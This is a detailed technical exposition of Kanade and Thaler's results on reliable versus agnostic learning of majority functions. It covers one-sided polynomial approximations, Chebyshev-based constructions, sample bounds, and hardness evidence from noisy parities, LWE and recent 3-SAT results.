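On a positive example that c* accepts, p*(x) may be far above 1, but its hinge loss is at most ε. L1 regression would penalise it heavily. For example, the OR polynomial equals 99 on an input with 50 true bits out of 100. The prediction is correct, but its distance from the label is 98, the same as the total for 49 wrong predictions at a distance of 2 each. The bound of 2·opt + ε on the average distance no longer holds, so the proof for L1 regression fails.

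Replacing the absolute distance with a hinge loss on both labels would not make the method work for agnostic learning. The best concept in that setting may make false positives, and p*(x) could also be 99 on one of them, giving a hinge loss of 100 for a single error. In reliable learning, c* makes no false positives, so with probability 1 it rejects every negative example in the sample. On those examples p*(x) is within ε of −1, so p* satisfies the constraints.

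The narrow band around −1 is also necessary because it makes every false negative add about the same loss. When c* misses a positive example, the hinge loss of p* is 1 − p*(x), which is between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. Minimising the total loss therefore approximately minimises the number of false negatives. A low threshold degree is not enough for the proof because it only guarantees that p* has the right sign. With only that guarantee, p* could be −1,000 on one missed example, which would then count about as much as 500 ordinary ones.

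### From the sample to fresh examples

The bounds so far apply only to the sample. To extend them to fresh examples, Kanade and Thaler use a theorem by Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson. For any polynomial p of bounded weight, the theorem limits how much the average loss on the sample can differ from the average loss on fresh examples, provided the loss is bounded and changes gradually with p(x).

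The hinge loss meets both conditions. Every monomial is +1 or −1, so |p(x)| is at most W and the hinge loss is at most W + 1. The hinge loss controls false negatives but does not count negative examples, so false positives need a separate loss. For these, Kanade and Thaler use a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as p(x) goes from −1 + ε to −1 + 2ε. The ramp replaces the jump from 0 to 1 at −1 + ε that would come from counting violations of p(x) ≤ −1 + ε. The table shows both losses for ε = 0.1.

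| p(x) | Hinge loss, if the label is positive | Ramp loss, if the label is negative |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| −0.85 | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

The ramp appears only in the proof. The constraints already make it zero on every example in the sample, so the learner never has to minimise it, which would be hard because the ramp is not convex.

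Let α be the largest difference that the theorem allows between average losses on the sample and on fresh examples. For false positives:

- The average ramp loss of p is zero on the sample, so it is at most α on fresh examples.
- The chance of a false positive on a negative example is at most its ramp loss plus ε/2.
- The false positive rate is therefore at most α + ε/2.

For false negatives, the proof compares p with p*:

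- The average hinge loss of p* is at most 2·opt+ + ε on fresh examples, because false negatives of c* cost about 2 each and the other positive examples at most ε.
- On the sample, it is therefore at most 2·opt+ + ε + α.
- The average hinge loss of p on the sample is no higher, since p is the best solution and p* is a permitted one.
- On fresh examples, the average hinge loss of p is at most 2·opt+ + ε + 2α.
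- A wrong answer on a positive example has a probability of at most half the hinge loss, so the false negative rate is at most opt+ + ε/2 + α.

With enough examples, α is at most ε/2. The false positive rate is then at most ε and the false negative rate at most opt+ + ε, as positive reliable learning requires.

Kanade and Thaler also give a version without random answers. It clips the values of p to [−1, 1] and draws a fresh sample of about 1/ε² examples. The classifier accepts inputs whose clipped value is at least t, the smallest threshold that keeps false positives to at most a fraction ε of the new sample. By the ramp bound, negative examples with p(x) above −1 + 2ε are rare, so t is at most about −1 + 2ε. Any positive example below t has a hinge loss close to 2, so the bound on the average hinge loss limits how many there can be. The false negative rate may slightly exceed opt+ + ε,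 but running the procedure with a smaller ε removes the excess.

### What degree and weight control

The full result is Kanade and Thaler's Theorem 5. If every concept in C has a positive one-sided ε-approximation of degree at most d and weight at most W, then C is positive reliably learnable from

m = max( 512·W²·d·log(2n)/ε⁴ , 64·(W + 1)²·log(1/δ)/ε² )

examples, in time polynomial in n^d and 1/ε. The same holds for negative one-sided approximations and negative reliable learning.

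The degree d controls the running time because it sets the number of features. It barely affects the number of examples, which depends mainly on the weight W. The stated running time is slightly incomplete because it omits the dependence on W. The program has to process all m examples, and m grows with W², so the omission matters if W is much larger than n^d.

The number of examples, m, depends on the number of input bits only through a logarithm. For instance, an OR of three bits has a polynomial of degree 1 and weight 5, whatever the total number of bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 680 million examples for 100 bits and 1.3 billion for 10,000 bits, which is less than twice as many. But elimination needs only on the order of 10,000 examples to learn disjunctions on 100 bits, so the theorem is more useful for classes that have no such method.

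A lower degree can require a higher weight. An AND of all n bits equals

−1 + 2 · (1 + x1)/2 · (1 + x2)/2 · ... · (1 + xn)/2,

which has weight at most 3 but degree n. Few examples are enough, but there are 2ⁿ features. At a degree near √n, there are far fewer features, but the weight may be about 2^(√n). Kanade and Thaler show that degrees in between also work. By limiting the weight in L1 regression, they agnostically learn conjunctions to fixed accuracy in time n^O(d) from about 2^(n/d) examples, for any d somewhat above √n. With 10,000 bits, raising d from 100 to 1,000 reduces 2^(n/d) from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms, at the price of a much longer running time.

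### When both one-sided degrees are low

A fully reliable learner has to run both the positive and negative versions of the linear program. The slower run limits its speed, so both one-sided degrees must be low for the learner to be fast.

The positive and negative one-sided degrees of some functions are very far apart. *The Approximate Degree of DNF and CNF Formulas* (Sherstov, 2022) constructs DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, each of constant length, whose positive one-sided degree is constant. This follows from the OR construction, because a polynomial of constant degree represents each short term exactly. The negative one-sided degree of these formulas is at least about n^0.99, and the exponent can be any number below 1. When Kanade and Thaler wrote, the best lower bound for such formulas was about n^(2/3). The linear program can therefore avoid false positives on these formulas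 in polynomial time, but it is hardly faster than brute force if it must avoid false negatives.

Kanade and Thaler show that there is a halfspace whose positive and negative one-sided degrees are both proportional to n, even though every halfspace has threshold degree 1. The proof uses the AND counterpart of the OR construction. If a halfspace had a negative one-sided approximation of low degree, the AND of two copies on separate bits would have one too, and hence a low threshold degree. But Sherstov had earlier found a halfspace for which this AND has threshold degree proportional to n.

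The remaining case, where both one-sided degrees are low and the approximate degree is high, is the useful one for full reliability. Nobody knows how large this gap can be in general. Pednekar and Podder study the conjecture that the approximate degree is at most a polynomial in the two one-sided degrees, using a measure that matches one-sided degree up to constant factors. For monotone functions, where changing a bit from false to true never changes the answer from positive to negative, they prove that the approximate degree is at most a constant times the fourth power of the larger one-sided degree. So if a monotone function's one-sided degrees are both at most d, the linear program takes time n^O(d) and L1 regression takes at most n^O(d⁴). Majority functions are monotone and have a quadratic gap, with one-sided degrees of about √n and an approximate degree of about n.

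## Majority functions: the fully reliable algorithm

A majority function's output depends only on how many of the chosen bits are true, and it changes only once, at the halfway point. Because the change comes there, majority is hard to approximate on both labels at once but much easier to approximate on either label alone.

Let t be the sum of n bits, each +1 or −1. A two-sided approximation to majority must be close to −1 for negative t, rise to about +1 as t goes from −1 to 1, and then stay there. If a polynomial of degree d stays between −1 and 1 for all t from −n to n, inequalities of Sergei Bernstein and Andrei Markov limit its slope to about d/n in the middle and d²/n at the ends. The approximation must have a slope of about 1 in the middle, so d must be of order n.

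A positive one-sided approximation only has to stay bounded from −n to −1. The polynomial now rises at the end of that range, where a degree of order √n is enough.

The first half of this argument is a rough version of a theorem that Ramamohan Paturi proved in 1992 for all symmetric functions, those that depend only on the number of true bits. *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026) uses the theorem to show that majority has degree of order n, and includes a computer-checked proof of it. Bun and Thaler (2023), in *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing*, give a version for every error ε between 2⁻ⁿ and 1/3. If k is the smallest number such that the function is constant on all inputs with between k and n − k true bits, the degree is of order √(nk) + √(n·log(1/ε)). The value of k is 1 for an OR and about n/2 for majority.

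### The Chebyshev polynomial

Kanade and Thaler build their one-sided approximation from Chebyshev polynomials, which start with T_0(u) = 1 and T_1(u) = u and continue by the rule

T_{d+1}(u) = 2u · T_d(u) − T_{d−1}(u).

T_d(u) has degree d and stays between −1 and 1 when u does. For u > 1, no polynomial of degree d with this property rises more steeply. If a ≥ 1 and d = ⌈a⌉, then T_d(1 + 1/a²) ≥ 2.

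For a majority of n bits, with n odd, the construction has three steps:

1. Let d be √n, rounded up.
2. Let G(t) = T_d(2t/n + 1).
3. Let P(t) = G(t)⁴/4 − 1, and use p(x) = P(x1 + ... + xn) as the approximation.

The second step rescales and shifts the sums so that those from −n to 0 fall between −1 and 1. On negative inputs, G(t) is therefore between −1 and 1. The smallest positive sum, t = 1, maps to 1 + 2/n, just outside the interval, where G(t) is at least 2, and G(t) keeps growing as t increases.

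The fourth power removes the sign of G and widens the gap. On negative inputs, G⁴/4 is between 0 and 1/4, so P is between −1 and −3/4. On positive inputs, G⁴/4 is at least 4, so P is at least 3. This makes p a positive one-sided approximation with error 1/4. (The paper prints the interval for negative inputs as [−3/4, 1], a misprint for [−1, −3/4].)

With nine bits, d is 3 and T_3(u) = 4u³ − 3u.

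| True bits | Sum t | Majority | G(t) | P(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | − | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −7 | − | 0.98 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −5 | − | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −3 | − | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| 4 | −1 | − | −0.45 | −0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | + | 3.64 | 43 |
| 6 | 3 | + | 13.5 | 8,348 |
| 7 | 5 | + | 31.3 | 240,002 |
| 8 | 7 | + | 59.1 | 3.0 million |
| 9 | 9 | + | 99 | 24.0 million |

The large values are harmless because the linear program doesn't penalize overshoot on positive examples. P has degree 4d, which is 12 here. This doesn't help on nine bits, where a polynomial of degree 9 can represent any function exactly. The construction first gives a degree lower than the number of bits at 21 bits, where 4d is 20.

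### Ties and the negative side

The class contains a majority for every subset of the bits, and half of the subsets have an even number of members, so ties are possible. Kanade and Thaler count a tie as positive, but P(0) is −3/4, so the polynomial would mislabel ties. The fix is to define s as the sum for odd subsets and the sum plus 1 for even ones. Then s is never zero, and its sign is always the label. When n is odd, s also stays between −n and n, so P(s) works for every subset with the same d.

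The empty subset always ties, so its majority function is always positive. The class lacks the always-negative function, which the benchmark for positive reliable learning requires. Adding it does not weaken the result, because the constant −1 approximates it exactly.

A fully reliable learner also needs negative one-sided approximations, which for majority are easy to get from the positive ones. Reversing the sign of s turns a positive input into a negative one, so −P(−s) is a negative one-sided approximation of the same degree as P. It is between 3/4 and 1 on positive inputs and at most −3 on negative inputs. OR has no such symmetry, which is why its two one-sided degrees differ so much.

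### Smaller errors

An error of 1/4 is too large for most purposes. Full reliability at ε = 0.1, for example, needs polynomials with an error of 0.025.

The Chebyshev construction can supply them at a somewhat higher degree. Write K for the value of G at t = 1 and replace the third step with

P(t) = 2 · (G(t)/K)² − 1.

This polynomial is between −1 and −1 + 2/K² on negative inputs and at least 1 on positive ones. Since K grows exponentially with d/√n, an error of ε requires a degree d of about √n · log(1/ε).

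Kanade and Thaler use a polynomial by Jeff Kahn, Nathan Linial and Alex Samorodnitsky with a better dependence on ε. It exploits the fact that the sum takes only whole-number values, so the polynomial can do anything in between. Shift the sum to t + n, so that negative inputs correspond to whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The polynomial is a product of two parts:

- factors that make it exactly zero at the whole numbers closest to 0 and to n − 1
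- a Chebyshev polynomial that keeps it small at the whole numbers in the middle

After scaling, the product equals 1 at n and increases from there. At degree k, its absolute value on the negative inputs is at most exp(−c·k²/(n·log n)) for some constant c. Doubling the product and subtracting 1 gives the required one-sided approximation. An error of ε requires k of order √(n · log n · log(1/ε)), so log(1/ε) now appears under the square root.

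No polynomial can do better by more than logarithmic factors in n. If (n − 1)/2 of the bits are fixed to false, the majority becomes an AND of the remaining (n + 1)/2. An AND is positive on only one input, so any overshoot there can be removed by scaling the polynomial. Its one-sided degree therefore equals its approximate degree, as Bun and Thaler note. *A note on quantum algorithms and the minimal degree of epsilon-error polynomials* (2008) cites a result of Harry Buhrman and colleagues that the approximate degree of an OR is of order √(n·log(1/ε)), and the same holds for an AND. A faster reliable learner for majorities would thus need something other than one-sided polynomials in the input bits.

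### The theorem

The linear program takes time polynomial in the number of monomials, which is at most about n^k, or 2^(k·log n). The weight of the polynomials, which controls the number of examples, is also at most exponential in k, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Putting these together, Kanade and Thaler show that majorities are positive reliably learnable and negative reliably learnable in time

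2^Õ(√(n·log(1/ε))),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Combining the two learners gives a fully reliable learner with the same time bound. The theorem holds for every input distribution and for arbitrary labels. The learner's abstention rate is within ε of the best pair under the 2009 definition.

Kanade and Thaler call this algorithm the "first evidence" that fully reliable learning "may be strictly easier than agnostic learning". The earlier DNF result suggested a gap only for positive reliable learning, in which the learner cannot abstain.

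"May be" is the right wording, because the paper's only evidence that agnostic learning is slower was that no distribution-free agnostic algorithm was known whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

### How large the gain is

On 10,001 bits, √n rounds up to 101, and the basic construction has degree 404. The next table compares the number of monomials up to that degree with the number of majorities in the class, which a learner could in principle try one by one.

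| Input bits | Degree 4d | Monomials, about | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 44 | 2^98 | 2^101 |
| 10,001 | 404 | 2^2,436 | 2^10,001 |
| 1,000,001 | 4,004 | 2^37,650 | 2^1,000,001 |

The gain is asymptotic, and neither method is practical at any of these sizes. On 101 bits the gain is almost zero. On 10,001 bits the exponent falls by a factor of four, but the number of monomials still has 734 digits. Solving the linear program also takes longer than writing down its variables. If the time grew as the cube of the number of variables, it would be about 2^7,300 steps.

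The constants in the basic construction are larger than necessary. With the K-scaled polynomial, degree 290 is enough to achieve the 0.025 error that full reliability requires at ε = 0.1 on 10,001 bits. That still leaves about 2^1,888 monomials, which is just as infeasible.

The method also needs an enormous number of examples. On the input with all 10,001 bits true, the degree-404 polynomial has a value of about 2^1,021, so its weight is at least that large. The sample bound grows with the square of the weight and therefore exceeds 2^2,000. Because the class has only 2^10,001 members, about n/ε² examples, or a million at ε = 0.1, contain enough information to find a nearly optimal one. The method needs many more because it searches a set of polynomials far larger than the set of majorities.

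### Weighted votes and disjunctions of majorities

The construction also works when votes have different weights. If a halfspace has whole-number weights, and the absolute values of its weights and threshold add up to W, then the weighted sum lies between −W and W. The same polynomials work with W in place of n, and their degree is about √(W·log(1/ε)). If every bit has a weight of at most 100, W is about 100n and the degree is about ten times that for majority. The exponent still grows more slowly than n as long as W is below n^(2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. At W = n², the bound on the degree reaches n, and the method is no better than the trivial polynomial.

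Kanade and Thaler also extend positive reliable learning to disjunctions of m majorities, which are positive whenever at least one of the majorities is. Their sum for ORs of functions requires each majority's polynomial to have an error of at most ε/m, and the resulting learner runs in time 2^Õ(√(n·log(m/ε))). Because m appears only inside a logarithm, learning a disjunction of n³ majorities takes little more time than learning a single one. The general OR theorem of Kalai and colleagues requires an agnostic learner for the individual majorities, so it would not give this result.

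Full reliability does not extend to disjunctions of majorities. A negative one-sided approximation of the disjunction must be close to 1 whenever any of the majorities is positive, and the sum of their negative approximations can fail this requirement. Suppose one majority has five true bits out of nine and another, on separate bits, has none. The disjunction is positive, but the first polynomial contributes about 0.99 and the second about −24 million, so the sum has the wrong sign.

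The situation is reversed for conjunctions of majorities. A single negative majority makes the conjunction negative, so a very low value never outweighs a correct positive value. These conjunctions are negative reliably learnable in the same time, but the method gives no positive reliable learner for them.

Kanade and Thaler prove no lower bound for disjunctions of plain majorities, so a better polynomial might exist for them. For disjunctions of weighted majorities, a lower bound follows from later work. An AND of w literals is a halfspace of total weight 2w − 1, because it is true exactly when the sum of the literals minus (w − 1) is positive. The DNF formulas with short terms that Sherstov constructed in 2022 are therefore disjunctions of low-weight halfspaces, and their negative one-sided degree is at least about n^0.99.

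Accepting a much larger error doesn't help with these formulas. For any fixed C, Sherstov's lower bound holds even when the permitted error is only 1/n^C less than the error a constant polynomial achieves.

### Two open questions

Kanade and Thaler's own example of a halfspace that defeats the method has weights exponential in n. It also relied on a proof by Sherstov that such a halfspace exists, which did not show how to construct one. *The Hardest Halfspace* (Sherstov, 2019) gives an algorithm that constructs one in polynomial time. The AND of two copies of this halfspace again has threshold degree of order n, so Kanade and Thaler's argument applies to it directly.

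They asked whether such an example requires exponential weights, that is, whether every halfspace with total weight at most 2^(n^(1−δ)) has a one-sided degree that grows more slowly than n.

The proof in *The Hardest Halfspace* implies that the answer is no, although Sherstov does not state this consequence. With bits written as 0 and 1, his halfspace has 2n inputs and checks the sign of

1/2 + (z1·x1 + ... + zn·xn) − m·(y1 + ... + yn).

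The zj are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1, chosen so that their sums over random subsets are spread almost evenly over the remainders modulo m. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a polynomial for this halfspace whose degree is at most a small constant times n.
2. For each whole number s between about −m and m, average the polynomial over suitable inputs on which the weighted sum, without the 1/2, equals s.
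3. Because of the even spread, these averages form a polynomial in s alone, of no higher degree.
4. An average of values within ε of −1 is within ε of −1, and an average of values above 1 − ε is above 1 − ε. A one-sided approximation of the halfspace thus becomes a one-sided approximation of the sign of s.
5. That polynomial is close to −1 at about m consecutive whole numbers and jumps at the next, which takes degree of order √m, just as for an AND of m bits.

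Sherstov sets m exponentially large to get the strongest possible bounds. For one-sided degree of order n, m = n² is enough, and the total weight is then only about 2n³. The method therefore cannot handle some halfspaces with polynomial weights. Neither this argument nor Kanade and Thaler's construction settles the case of weights between about n² and n³.

Kanade and Thaler also ask whether a learner for majorities can learn from fewer examples by using polynomials of higher degree and lower weight, as a learner for conjunctions can.

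Later work has settled much of the two-sided version. Huang and Viola's *Approximate Degree-Weight and Indistinguishability* (2020) shows that an OR has an approximation of degree of order k and weight 2^O(n·log(1/ε)/k) for any k ≥ √(n·log(1/ε)), and gives tight results for all symmetric functions. But the question here is about degrees between √n and n, and two-sided approximations of majority need degree of order n. *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena* (2019) is similarly limited, because its construction relies on the function having the same value on nearly all inputs, while majority's values are split evenly.

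Majorities cannot have a better trade-off than conjunctions, because fixing half of the bits to false turns a majority into an AND without increasing the degree or the weight. It is less clear whether they can match it. The constructions for conjunctions build on the exact polynomial for AND, which has very low weight. The exact polynomial for majority has weight about 2^(n/2), far more than the Chebyshev polynomial of degree about √n, so raising the degree does not by itself reduce the weight. The one-sided question for majorities appears to still be open.

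## How strong the evidence is that agnostic learning of majorities is slow

Kanade and Thaler's only evidence that agnostic learning is slower was that nobody knew of a distribution-free agnostic learner for majorities that runs in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

An algorithm that was unknown in 2014 could still be found. Two kinds of proof give reason to doubt that it will be. Some show that the known technique cannot produce such an algorithm, and others show that the algorithm would solve another problem believed to be hard. The second kind supports a larger claim than Kanade and Thaler made, but only when the learner has to be very accurate.

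### Why L1 regression fails

The distribution-free guarantee for L1 regression relies on low-degree polynomials that are close to the concept on every input, and majority has no such polynomial. But the learner faces only one distribution at a time, and each distribution may have its own low-degree polynomial that is close to majority under that distribution.

Choosing a different polynomial for each distribution does not help, by a minimax argument. In the corresponding game, one player chooses a polynomial p of degree at most d, the other chooses an input x, and the first player's loss is the distance between p(x) and the majority of x. This distance is convex in p, so the convex version of John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If every distribution over inputs had such a polynomial with an average distance of at most 1/3, then a single polynomial would be within 1/3 of majority on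 every input. No such polynomial exists unless d is of order n. So there is a distribution on which every polynomial of lower degree is, on average, more than 1/3 away from majority.

The same duality also supplies labels that defeat the regression itself and not just its proof. For any d below the approximate degree, there are a distribution and a labelling such that:

- the majority of all n bits has an error rate below 1/3
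- the average of p(x)·y is zero for every polynomial p of degree at most d

Since y is +1 or −1, |p(x) − y| is at least 1 − p(x)·y. The average distance of any such polynomial from the labels is therefore at least 1. The zero polynomial achieves exactly 1, so the regression can return it, and its constant predictions are wrong half the time.

This already happens with three bits if all eight inputs are equally likely and the label is positive when the number of true bits is even.

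| True bits | Inputs | Label | Majority | (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 | Distance from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | + | − | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | − | − | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | + | + | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | − | + | 1 | 2 |

Majority matches the label on six of the eight inputs. Thresholding the polynomial (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 at zero gives majority, but the polynomial's average distance from the labels is 1, the same as the zero polynomial's. No polynomial of degree 2 does better. For larger n the hard distribution is no longer uniform, but low-degree polynomials fail in the same way.

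Bun and Steinke (2014), in *Weighted Polynomial Approximations*, call L1 regression essentially the only known technique for agnostically learning halfspaces in many dimensions. They also show that it can fail on an easy problem, learning a single cut point on a line. If the density of the points falls off like exp(−|x|^0.99), slightly more slowly than an exponential, polynomials cannot approximate the sign function arbitrarily well, whatever their degree, so regression cannot learn the cut point to arbitrary accuracy. The problem is easy because a learner can try every cut between neighbouring sample points and keep the best, which is fast and works for every distribution.

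### Replacing polynomials with other features

Polynomials may be the wrong features. Karl Wimmer used a different family of functions to learn halfspaces under distributions where all inputs with the same number of true bits are equally likely. Bun and Steinke report that polynomial regression cannot learn even disjunctions under such distributions.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov ruled out this workaround for arbitrary distributions in *Lower Bounds for Agnostic Learning via Approximate Rank* (2010). Take any list of r functions on n bits, and suppose that for each majority, some weighted sum of the functions is within 1/3 of it on every input. Then r is at least of order 2ⁿ/n. The trivial list, with one function for each possible input, has 2ⁿ functions, so choosing a better list gains almost nothing. The minimax argument also works for any fixed list, so adapting the weights to the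 distribution doesn't help here either.

This result is strong, but it applies only to learners that run regression on features fixed before they see any data. It does not cover learners that choose features after looking at the inputs, or learners that don't use regression.

The history of disjunctions is a reason not to read too much into this bound. Klivans and Sherstov also proved that approximating disjunctions takes 2^Ω(√n) features, which matches the running time of L1 regression. Kanade and Thaler mentioned the two barriers together and concluded that passing either one would require "substantially new ideas". Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren have since passed the barrier for disjunctions with a 2^(n^(1/3)) learner. This is consistent with the bound on features, which doesn't apply to every learning algorithm.

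### Noisy parities

Hardness results apply to every algorithm, provided that some other problem is hard. The most useful such problem here is learning parity with noise (LPN), in which the learner must find a hidden subset S of n bits. The learner sees uniformly random inputs, each labelled with the parity of its bits in S, but noise flips each label with some fixed probability below 1/2, say 10%.

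Without noise, Gaussian elimination on the linear equations finds S. With noise, elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. At a noise rate of 10%, a sum of 50 equations is correct only about 50.0007% of the time.

In *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues linked this problem to agnostic learning through the slight correlation between a parity and a majority on the same k bits. Each additional true bit flips the parity but changes the majority only at the halfway point, so agreements and disagreements nearly cancel on each side of that point. Because of the small remainder, either the parity or its negation agrees with the majority on a fraction of about 1/2 + 0.4/√k of the inputs. In the three-bit table, the agreement is 75%. At 10,001 bits it is 50.4%, and label noise of 10% reduces this to 50.32%.

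An agnostic learner that is accurate enough has to pick up this faint signal, and a solver for LPN can use it as a detector:

1. Choose a bit i and replace it in every example with a fresh coin flip.
2. Run the agnostic learner for majorities on the result, once with the given labels and once with all labels reversed.
3. Check on new examples, altered in the same way, whether either hypothesis beats 50%.

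If bit i belongs to S, the labels become independent of the inputs, and no hypothesis can beat 50%. If it doesn't, the majority on S keeps its small advantage in one of the two runs, and the learner must come within ε of it. So 2n runs are enough to identify S. At a noise rate of 10%, the learner needs ε of about 0.16/√n, or 0.16% for 10,000 bits.

How slow agnostic learning must be therefore depends on how hard LPN is. The classic algorithm, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes 2^O(n/log n) steps at a constant noise rate. It adds pairs of examples that agree on a block of bits, which removes the block at once and keeps the number of additions small. If no algorithm for LPN is much faster, agnostic learning of majorities to accuracy 0.16/√n also takes nearly 2^(n/log n) steps.

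The fully reliable learner is much faster at that accuracy, taking 2^Õ(√n) steps with ε near 1/√n, because its exponent depends on ε only through √(log(1/ε)). So if LPN at a constant noise rate takes more than 2^(n^0.51) steps, fully reliable learning of majorities is strictly easier than agnostic learning when ε is about 0.16/√n. Kanade and Thaler do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem and the reduction above.

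The separation is weaker than the 2^Ω(n) suggested by the lack of a known faster algorithm. Learning parity with noise (LPN) can be solved in time 2^O(n/log n), which is 2^o(n), so this kind of reduction from LPN cannot rule out an agnostic learner that also runs in time 2^o(n).

The accuracy requirement is a more serious restriction. At a fixed ε such as 10% or 1%, only parities on at most about 1/ε² bits agree with a majority strongly enough that the learner must detect them. Trying all subsets of that size takes polynomial time, so these parities don't provide a hard problem to reduce from. L1 regression agnostically learns halfspaces, which include majorities, on uniformly random bits in polynomial time at any fixed accuracy. Any hardness at fixed accuracy must therefore come from less regular input distributions. For those, the main evidence that agnostic learning is slower than reliable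 learning is still that no fast agnostic algorithm is known.

Klivans and Pravesh Kothari later carried a version of LPN with small hidden subsets over to halfspaces on Gaussian inputs.

### Other hardness results

An agnostic learner for majorities can also learn conjunctions agnostically, since a majority becomes an AND when just under half of its bits are fixed to false. Extending each input with the negations of its bits and n − 1 false bits is enough, and roughly triples the input's length. The learner still works on these extended inputs because it must work for every distribution, including ones in which some bits are constant and others are copies.

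Such a learner can also be used to learn DNF formulas. Suppose a DNF formula with s terms labels the data and half the examples are positive. At least one term accepts at least 1/s of the positives and no negatives, so its error is at most 1/2 − 1/(2s). An agnostic learner with ε = 1/(4s) therefore has error at most 1/2 − 1/(4s), slightly better than random guessing. Boosting, a standard method that trains many weak hypotheses on reweighted data and combines them by majority vote, turns this small advantage into an accurate classifier.

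Agnostic learning of majorities is therefore at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, a connection that Bun and Steinke trace to a 1995 paper on halfspaces. Whether DNF formulas can be PAC learned in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem, so a polynomial-time agnostic learner for majorities is unlikely. But the known 2^(n^(1/3)) algorithm for DNF formulas is faster than the reliable learner for majorities, so this connection cannot establish a gap between agnostic and reliable learning of majorities.

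Similar results follow from assuming that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, s is a secret vector of n whole numbers modulo q. The problem is to tell pairs (a, ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q) apart from uniformly random pairs, where a is a random vector, ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and s, and e is a small random error. LPN is much like LWE with q = 2, except that its errors are rare rather than small. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2009 that PAC learning intersections of halfspaces is hard if LWE is. By the same boosting argument, agnostically learning a single halfspace is also hard if LWE is, at least when the best error rate is close to 50%. They assumed only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, so their result rules out only polynomial-time learners.

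The NP-hardness results do not apply here, because they assume that the learner must output a halfspace, and an agnostic learner need not. Under that assumption, even slightly beating 50% accuracy is NP-hard when some halfspace fits nearly all the data. Servedio classes such results as representation-dependent because they limit the form of the answer and not the ability to predict.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

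The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of at most three literals. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, and researchers derived many lower bounds from it. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

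2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

for clauses of any fixed length.

None of the hardness results above assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they would all still hold if it were false. But a 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT might directly give the missing agnostic learner. A learner could draw about n/ε² examples, enough to identify a nearly optimal majority, and use a 3-SAT solver to find the subset of bits whose majority fits as many of them as possible.

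*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that the algorithm's method can also count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j of m clauses, in time 2^O(m/√(log m)), so maximising the number of satisfied constraints is not the obstacle. If each example translated into a constant number of short clauses, m would be proportional to n at fixed ε, and the learner would run in time 2^o(n).

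The constraints are too long to write directly as 3-SAT clauses, because whether a majority fits an example depends on all n choices of which bits to include, and a clause has at most three literals. The standard remedy is to compute the count step by step, with a new variable for each step, which takes on the order of n variables per example and n²/ε² in total. With 100 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about a million variables to represent 100 yes-or-no choices. The new algorithm divides the exponent by only about √(log n)/log log n, so an encoding with even n · log n variables would be slower than trying every subset.

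Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes the same difficulty for a clique problem on a k × k grid of vertices. Encoding that problem directly as satisfiability requires either clauses of growing length or too many variables for the new algorithms to help. The obvious encoding of majorities is also far too large, though a more compact one may exist.

The task is more naturally described as a circuit with two layers. The n choices feed one threshold gate per example, and a final gate checks whether enough examples are satisfied. In 2016, Suguru Tamaki gave an algorithm for circuits of this kind with somewhat fewer than n² gates, which is enough for n/ε² examples at fixed ε. It beats exhaustive search by more than any polynomial factor, but the exponent in its running time is still n minus a lower-order term. Agnostic learning of majorities can therefore be done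 in less than 2ⁿ time, but the improvement is far too small to affect the comparison with 2^(√n).

The new 3-SAT algorithms have an exponent larger than n/log n, so even with a perfect encoding they would solve LPN more slowly than the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

### Whether LPN and LWE still look hard

New results on the cryptographic assumptions also appeared in autumn 2026. In November, Anthropic shared findings on lattices, the mathematical objects behind LWE, with a group of cryptographers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These variants replace the random vectors of LWE with algebraically structured ones to make encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of structured components,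 the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, where n is the size of each component.

The hardness results for learning use plain LWE, which lacks this structure. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and no faster classical attack on those built on either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices, which use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run slightly faster than exponential time.

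An older challenge to plain LWE dates from April 2024, when Yilei Chen claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain parameters, but one step of the proof was wrong. Zhang proposed a replacement for the faulty step in September 2025, according to *Beyond LWE* (2026). Learning theorists still rely on the assumption that LWE is hard. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), from November, assumes that it is hard even for algorithms with far more than polynomial time.

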